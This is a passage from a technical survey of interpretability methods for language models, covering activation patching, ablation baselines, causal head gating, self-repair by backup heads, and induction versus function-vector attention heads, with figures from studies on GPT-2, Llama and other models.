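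In a worked example from a study of gender bias, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect through one neuron is measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting only that neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man".

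To study attention heads, the researchers used longer sentences, changed "she" to "he", and swapped the attention weights, which determine how much a head draws on each token. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is nonlinear.

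Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, offer an explanation. They prove that the two directions of patching differ by an interaction term,

$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x^*)) + Y(x^*)$$

which for the hut is 4.0 − 2.6 − 3.0 + 0.5 = −1.1. Denoising gives 2.1, and noising gives 2.1 − 1.1 = 1.0. (They follow a different convention from Pearl and call the noising figure the natural indirect effect, so two papers that use the term may have measured different things.) The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

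$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much changing the prompt changes the head's output, $\delta_B$ is how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and the last factor measures how far the rest of the model is from linear. Vig and colleagues changed a single pronoun in the prompt, so $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ were both small.

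When the prompts differ more, the interaction can dominate the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined indirect object identification, a standard test task for GPT-2 small in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In the altered prompts, random distinct names replace the originals, so no name occurs twice. One head, number 9 in layer 9 by the usual count, copies the right name to the output. Restoring its clean output in the altered run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting its output in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first among the 144 heads by one method and twelfth by the other.

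Nine heads that help the model detect which name is repeated show the opposite pattern. Restoring any one of them alone has almost no effect, but all nine rank among the 26 most important heads when importance is measured by noising. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss either the redundant heads or the interdependent ones.

Choosing altered prompts that are very close to the clean ones can reduce the problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends something similar, replacing key tokens with similar ones, partly because some other ways of corrupting a prompt seem to make the model behave abnormally. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues simply swapped the two names, the correlation between the rankings from the two directions rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But noising then missed all four induction heads in the known circuit, which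 find an earlier occurrence of the current word. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so these heads do much the same thing in both runs. Agreement between the two directions therefore doesn't show that patching has found every head that matters.

### When the replacement changes the conclusion

The same uncertainty affects ordinary ablation, where researchers replace a head's output with zeros, a mean or a resampled output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the head's information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by contradicting other components so badly that later layers malfunction.

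Their remedy is to search for the least harmful constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\ a), f(x)\big) \big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $f(x; a)$ is its output with the head fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$, because even a random replacement is drawn from constants that each do at least as much average damage as $a^*$. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

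The attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small were ablated one at a time on the names task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was typically a side effect of setting the component's output to zero.

The choice of replacement also changed how good an existing explanation looked. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2 small perform the names task. Li and Janson cut all the other connections to see how well the hand-picked set alone could reproduce the model's output. With mean, resample or paired-prompt replacements, an automated search found smaller sets that came 84–85% closer to the original output than the hand-picked set did, which makes the earlier explanation look poor. With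 optimal ablation, the best set of the same size was only 29% closer.

Optimal ablation can also miss a head that the score depends on. If a head produces the same output on every question in a benchmark, the search can find that output and use it as the replacement, so the measured effect is zero. The method measures how much the model relies on the prompt-specific information in a head's output, which is usually the right thing to measure when distinguishing recall from computation.

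The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated individual units that respond to grammar and compared the drops in accuracy. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the units' mean values were almost exactly zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same, but in GPT-2 the means were often well away from zero. Much of the classic work on attention heads used GPT-2, so zero ablation may be a bigger problem in that work than in work on newer models.

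*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing head outputs with zeros or with their means gave similar results in a case closer to capability testing. The test targeted the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Using zeros cut performance on those problems by about 41%, and using means cut it by about 36%. Performance on a general measure fell by 1% with either method.

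In a hobbyist's 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results. The experiment measured the activity of an internal feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated phrase. Setting the output of head 3 in layer 12 to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head was driving it. But replacing the head's output with its mean increased the activity by 7%, and no head in that layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation. The experiment covered one layer of one model and measured a feature rather than a test score, so it is more useful as a warning about method than as a finding about Gemma.

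Mean ablation is not always better than zero ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 whether it was applied to a group of heads associated with reasoning or to a comparison group. The paper therefore relies on zero ablation, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way. That is a fair reading of zero ablation, but the fact that it separates the groups better doesn't prove that it measures the right thing.

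If replacing a head's output with zeros does great damage but replacing it with its mean does none, the model depends on something the head supplies on every prompt, and doesn't depend on that head alone for anything specific to the current prompt. The head is therefore probably not where the model looks up or works out the boiling point at 3,000 metres.

### Learning a gate for every head

Testing heads one at a time is also slow, because a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads needs $L \times H$ separate evaluations. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little. But the heads' separate effects can't simply be added together, because a head that looks unimportant alone can matter in combination with others. On the names task,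 Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by replacing just the 26 heads in the known circuit. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when it wasn't.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, deal with all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $g_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 is a zero ablation. They then freeze the model's own weights and adjust the gates to maximize

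$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x;\ G) + \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(g_{\ell,h})$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct answers more likely. The second is a slight pressure on every gate, upwards if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if it is negative ($\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate, capped so that it cannot dominate). Without this pressure, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous, because the head might be essential or it might make no difference. So Nam and colleagues fit the gates first with $\lambda = 0$, then from that starting point once with each sign, and compare the results:

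| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to keep it | Gate under pressure to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

The method needs only questions and answers, with no paired prompts, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. That would make it practical for a benchmark such as WMDP, where writing a matching altered version of every question would be laborious. Nam and colleagues tested it on harmless tasks, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems and 65% to common-sense questions. For mathematics, only 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

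These roles varied when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one fit, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They infer that the model contains several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure. Either way, a single fit does not show that the heads it picks out are the only place where the model does the task.

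Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if removing a set of components changes a model's behaviour, this is evidence that the chosen ablation has an effect on the tested prompts, but "not yet a unique localisation". A separate test is needed to establish whether the effect carries over to new prompts.

Gating agrees reasonably well with patching. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, heads that patching had identified as carrying information about the task had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, when each head was given its highest score from repeated fits. Nam and colleagues think that patching misses many relevant heads, though the heads it identifies are usually relevant, and that gating finds more relevant heads but also produces more false positives. Gating also doesn't show what a facilitating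 head computes, and setting a gate to zero has the same drawbacks as any other zero ablation.

A variant of the method partly shows what the heads do. Nam and colleagues took six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, and wrote each in two versions. One version had ten worked examples from which the model had to infer the task, and the other had an instruction and a single example. They fitted one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of five tasks while destroying it on the other, then tested the gates on the sixth task. Gates fitted to destroy learning from examples reduced accuracy on that version of the sixth task to zero. In most cases the model could still follow the instruction, but when making singular nouns plural, its accuracy with the instruction fell from 98% to 21%. The heads for inferring the task and the heads for carrying it out seem to overlap more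 on some tasks than on others.

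## Controls, measurement limits and backup components

If ablating a few attention heads lowers a benchmark score by ten points, those heads may be where the model retrieves its answers. The score could also have fallen because the code removed something other than those heads, or because removing any heads from those layers would lower it as much. An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate for the missing heads.

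Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines several of these problems using two harmless tasks on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the copying task, the model sees four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it should complete sums of two numbers between 1 and 20.

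### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into one list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection $W_O$, to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream:

$$o = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Here $z_h$ is what head $h$ produces before the projection, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies it. Setting $z_5$ to zero removes only head 5.

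Every number in $o$ is a sum over all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of these numbers deletes about a twelfth of each head's contribution and leaves most of head 5's in place. This mistake is easy to make because $o$ has the same length as the list that should be edited and is easier to reach in code.

Huang found this mistake while auditing existing code. On the copying task, the head effects computed with the mistake had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

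The mistake is hard to notice because the wrong version also changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking of heads. Huang's code therefore checks before any experiment that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's input to the projection, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

### Scores with no room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of the sums. Because ablation cannot lower a score of zero, measuring accuracy would have made every head that mattered for copying look harmless to arithmetic, and therefore perfectly specialized. Accuracy on copying could fall, but only if the damage were large enough to change the model's top prediction.

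The floor on a four-option benchmark is usually 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained already scored about that level on fill-in biology questions, so we could have learned little about those scores from an ablation.

The log-probability of the correct answer avoids both limits. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by $e$, or about 2.72. GPT-2 small averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, a probability of 44%, and −7.44 nats on the sums, or about 1 in 1,700. In the first hut example, the ablation cut B's probability from 64% to 42%, a loss of 0.42 nats, but the question still counted as correct.

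A log-probability can keep falling when performance is already at the floor, but the drop is then harder to interpret. GPT-2 small cannot do these sums, so a drop below −7.44 probably reflects a change in how the model guesses numbers rather than damage to an ability to add.

### Selecting heads and testing them

Picking the five largest of 144 measurements favors those that random error pushed upward. If no head had any real effect and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the top five would still average about 0.11 nats.

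Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects on the other. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was also very similar on the two halves (rank correlation 0.974).

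A matched control applies the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen components in similar positions. Across 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average effect was 0.029 nats. Four of the tested heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model, so Huang also made 1,000 draws that matched the number of tested heads in each layer. These averaged 0.051 nats. No draw of either kind reached the tested heads' effect of 0.412 nats, so the p-value is the smallest the method can produce, (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001.

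So these five heads matter for copying. The comparison averages the effects of ablating one head at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of removing all five together. Whether the heads matter specifically for copying depends on selectivity, which is how much more an ablation damages the target task than other tasks.

Huang measured selectivity by subtracting the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, and ablating one of these heads also damaged arithmetic by about 0.27 nats on average. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the effect on copying persisted, but the evidence of selectivity weakened, with the difference falling to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

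On DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the selectivity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Neither outcome deserves much weight, though, because neither model could do the comparison task.

### Backup heads

A small drop after ablation can also mislead, by making components that matter look unimportant. On the names task, three heads in GPT-2 small help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

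When Gong and colleagues ablated three heads, eight others roughly tripled their direct contribution to the logit difference, from 0.57 to 1.68. They then fixed those eight heads' outputs at their intact-model values, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Self-repair is the partial takeover of an ablated component's work by other components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described how ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to make the network robust to missing parts.

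Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They compared two changes, the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head. They argue that self-repair is tolerable when looking for a model's important components, because a few matter far more than the rest and still rank near the top even when repair hides some of their effect. Borderline components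 are more likely to be misclassified.

### Compensation without a backup

Some apparent repair happens without any other component taking over the removed head's role. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's magnitude. Removing a head often reduces that magnitude, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they offer the figure only as a guide.

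Cancellation can have the same result. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one, which depends on the first's output, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the self-repair in final MLP layers to small groups of neurons that behave like this.

Some attention heads also contribute to self-repair. They lower the logit of a token that the model is already about to predict. If an ablation makes the model less inclined to predict that token, these heads suppress it less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the names task to two such heads in GPT-2 small. The other backup heads work differently.

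Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the compensating components are already pulling against the signal before anyone ablates it. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal in steps, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no information about truth and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict:

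$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until some point and then rise. But for 68 of the 81 units tested, the contribution followed a sloping straight line, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at the doses in between fairly well. The researchers had picked units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the share of negative slopes is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests, though the two teams used different tasks and measures.

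The names task fits this account reasonably well. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads.

Cancellation also seems to be common in newer models even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence about self-repair comes from GPT-2, so estimates of its size may not apply to the models researchers would test for hazardous knowledge.

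A small drop after ablation does not show that a component is unimportant. If a later unit cancels most of what the component writes, the drop accurately measures the net effect but not the component's large contribution. If another component takes over, the drop can be small even though the model needs one of the two to do the job.

### Looking for backups

Measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same ablation effect until the main component is gone. Their method therefore measures each head $u$ twice, with the main set of heads $S$ present and with it removed:

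$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's logits, the other subscripts list the heads removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in the logits alters the model's predictions. The candidate backups are heads whose removal has a larger effect on predictions after $S$ is removed.

On the names task, growth ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution scores computed on the intact model reached 67%. A score based on which heads are active together reached 93%, but removing its top-ranked heads matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. Growth's figure fell to 40% when the heads initially removed were replaced with other groups of three that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not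 just on the amount of damage. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Five induction heads or thirty

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what followed it. Copying from the prompt is the clearest form of narrow retrieval, so backups for these heads matter especially here. Rushing and Nanda remarked in passing that induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair, but later results suggest that removing the obvious induction heads can still leave much of a model's copying intact.

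Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of GPT-2 small using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, Wang computed how well the directions in which the first writes line up with the directions that the second reads:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\| \, \|W\|}$$

$W$ is the first head's writing matrix, $R$ is the second's reading matrix, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the strongly connected heads into five groups. One group, made up of thirty heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads.

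To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model's average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) was 12.61 nats in the first block and 0.21 in the second. The 12.40-nat difference is the induction gain, since the model can predict random tokens only by copying. Mean ablation of the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the gain, and ablating all thirty heads removed 94.7%. Ablating random sets of thirty heads from the same layers typically removed 2–3%.

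For the other 25 heads, separate ablations poorly predicted the effect of a joint one. Removing the head that tracks the previous token destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%, which was within the range of their random controls. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Wang takes this as a sign of redundancy, but some of these heads may supply information that the induction heads need rather than copy anything themselves.

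Huang selected five heads, none of which was among the five known induction heads, although both studies used copying tasks on GPT-2 small. Huang zeroed one head at a time, which favours early heads that many other heads depend on and can miss heads whose function other heads partly duplicate.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed, with medians for the random sets.

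| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

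(A figure above 100 means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.)

In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five strongest induction heads had almost no effect on copying. Removing larger groups of heads disrupted copying much more but was less selective. The thirty heads removed from GPT-2 small are a fifth of the model's total, and removing them raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads. In GPT-2 large, removing the larger group raised the loss by 4.8 nats, enough to make the model useless for most purposes.

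Two of the controls failed. In GPT-Neo, removing 32 random heads typically destroyed most of the induction gain, and nearly all of it when the heads came from the same layers as the group. Wang treats that model as a warning rather than as evidence. In Pythia 2.8B, the group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a control drawn from the same layers had to reuse 222 of the group's heads. Removing random heads from outside the group did little damage, but those heads came from a different mix of layers.

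Wang drew only five random sets for each comparison. Five draws cannot give a p-value below 1/6 under the formula in Huang's study. The gap in GPT-2 small is too wide for this limit to matter much, but it would matter for a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

### Interpreting the result of an ablation

Suppose a researcher ablates a group of copying heads in an open model and reruns WMDP's robust biology questions.

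Suppose removing the chosen heads sharply lowers the log-probability of correct answers on questions not used to choose them, while removing matched random heads barely lowers it. The model then needs something the chosen heads supply. If removing them also harmed unrelated tasks, that would suggest they have a general function. Even a selective drop does not show what the heads do, because they might only carry the letter of the chosen option to the output. Huang ranks causal claims in five levels: correlation, decodable information, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. A large drop with a clean control reaches the third level.

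If ablating the matched control does similar damage, the researcher needs to find out why. The control may share heads with the target group, as in Pythia 2.8B, in which case a better control may make the experiment usable. If the model fails no matter which heads are removed, the drop in score is not evidence for or against retrieval. Removing fewer heads, or replacing their outputs with a mean instead of zero, might reduce this general damage.

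If an ablation leaves the benchmark score unchanged, the researcher should first check that the code removed the right values and that the score had room to fall, then test the same ablation on a task that the model can only do by copying. In GPT-2 small, 39% of the induction gain remains after ablating the five induction heads, so an unchanged benchmark score would be weak evidence against copying. Ablating thirty heads leaves only about 5% of the gain, so an unchanged score would be much harder to explain by this kind of copying.

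## Copying heads and the effect of removing them

When the hut question comes with a page from the guest book, only attention heads can move the figure of 90 °C from that page to the model's answer. Heads that move a token from the prompt to the output are called copying heads. Most research on them concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, and retrieval heads, which find the relevant passage in a long prompt. If a benchmark score comes from copying, removing these heads should lower it. But a drop in the score wouldn't show that it came from copying alone, because a model that reasons about its prompt also has to copy from it.

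### How an induction head works

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which such heads would continue with "sat on the mat". The rule works whatever A and B are, so it also applies to sequences that never occurred in training.

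The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. For example, when a model processes the random words "lamp river seven cork lamp river", a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "seven" then contains information about "river". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "river" uses this information to give most of its attention to "seven", and it writes a vector that raises the logit of "seven". A model with only one layer cannot do this, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output as input.

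Ablating the previous-token head should in principle stop the copying too, but it may have little effect, as Wang found in GPT-2 small. This may be because other heads supply the same information.

To find induction heads, researchers use repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, write out 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$, and score each head $h$ by

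$$S_I(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $a_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed $r_i$ the first time. For the last term, $r_{51}$ is the first token of the repeat. A head that gives the right position 90% of its attention for 40 of the tokens and 10% for the other 10 scores (36 + 1)/50 = 0.74. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores between 0.01 and 0.02. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 1,000 random sequences.

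The score measures where a head attends but not what it writes. Olsson and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also requires the head to make the repeated token more likely.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads do much more than repeat text word for word. A "fuzzy" version could match tokens that are similar but not identical, such as a word and its translation, and might explain most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They had good causal evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability in small models without MLPs, but described their evidence for large models as correlational.

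### Removing induction heads from pattern tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the idea by ablation in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Their prompts contained labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had the label "Bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. Without examples, both models scored close to chance.

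They scored the heads much as above, using a random sequence repeated four times, and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. The top 1% of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads is about ten. Removing those ten lowered accuracy on the repetition task with ten examples from 91.3% to 59.7%, while removing random heads lowered it to 85.9%.

The table shows what happened to Llama 3 8B at 3%, or about 31 heads. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

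| Task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion, 10 examples | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding, 10 examples | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |

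(Recursion here means a sequence like "V D D D", and centre-embedding one like "X B V B X". Chance is 50% with two labels and 25% with four.)

For the column on blocking, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. On the letter tasks, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, which is decent evidence that the heads matter because of their induction pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal, cutting accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possibility is that a blocked head attends to something irrelevant and writes misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

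The word-pair tasks make it harder to equate copying with narrow retrieval. A fruit followed by an animal might be labeled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". When the test pair was "mango shark", no other pair in the examples began with "mango", so the model had to treat different fruits as alike rather than find an earlier "mango" and repeat its label. "Foo" is in the prompt and the model presumably copies it from there, but choosing it over "Bar" requires a generalization that works on new pairs.

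Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks, measuring how much accuracy improved when the prompt included ten examples instead of none. For Llama 3 8B, removing 1% of heads, all of them induction heads, cut this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. The exception was a hate-speech test, where removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones. On the other tasks, accuracy fell less without examples than with them, which suggests that the heads mainly help the model use the examples.

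### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt think studies like this one credited the wrong heads. They instead credit function-vector heads, whose output represents the task inferred from examples. Given the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, tall:", such a head would pass something like "give the opposite" to later layers.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, which gives $\bar a$. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and patch in the average:

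$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde p;\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$, such as its probability. If patching one head raises the probability of "short" from 5% to 9%, that head's score on the prompt is 0.04. This patching is a form of denoising that uses an averaged output.

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction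 scores can therefore damage the function-vector mechanism too.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by sparing the top 2% of one kind when removing the other. They used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that had not been used to score the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

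The separation is incomplete, because a head just outside the top 2% can still partly perform the function that the cutoff was meant to exclude. That applies to both sets, though, so it doesn't easily explain why removing one set did so much more damage.

The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In their tasks, the correct answer is always a label that appears in the prompt, whereas in an antonym task the right word is usually absent from the examples, so copying cannot supply it. The blocking experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it cut off attention to earlier labels, which a function-vector head presumably also has to read to infer the task.

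The result also depends on the measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads seem to help a model use earlier text in general, even when it can learn a task from ten examples without them.

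In the Pythia models, induction heads also formed earlier in training, at around step 1,000 of 143,000, compared with around step 16,000 for function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do several jobs at once, but think this fits poorly with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

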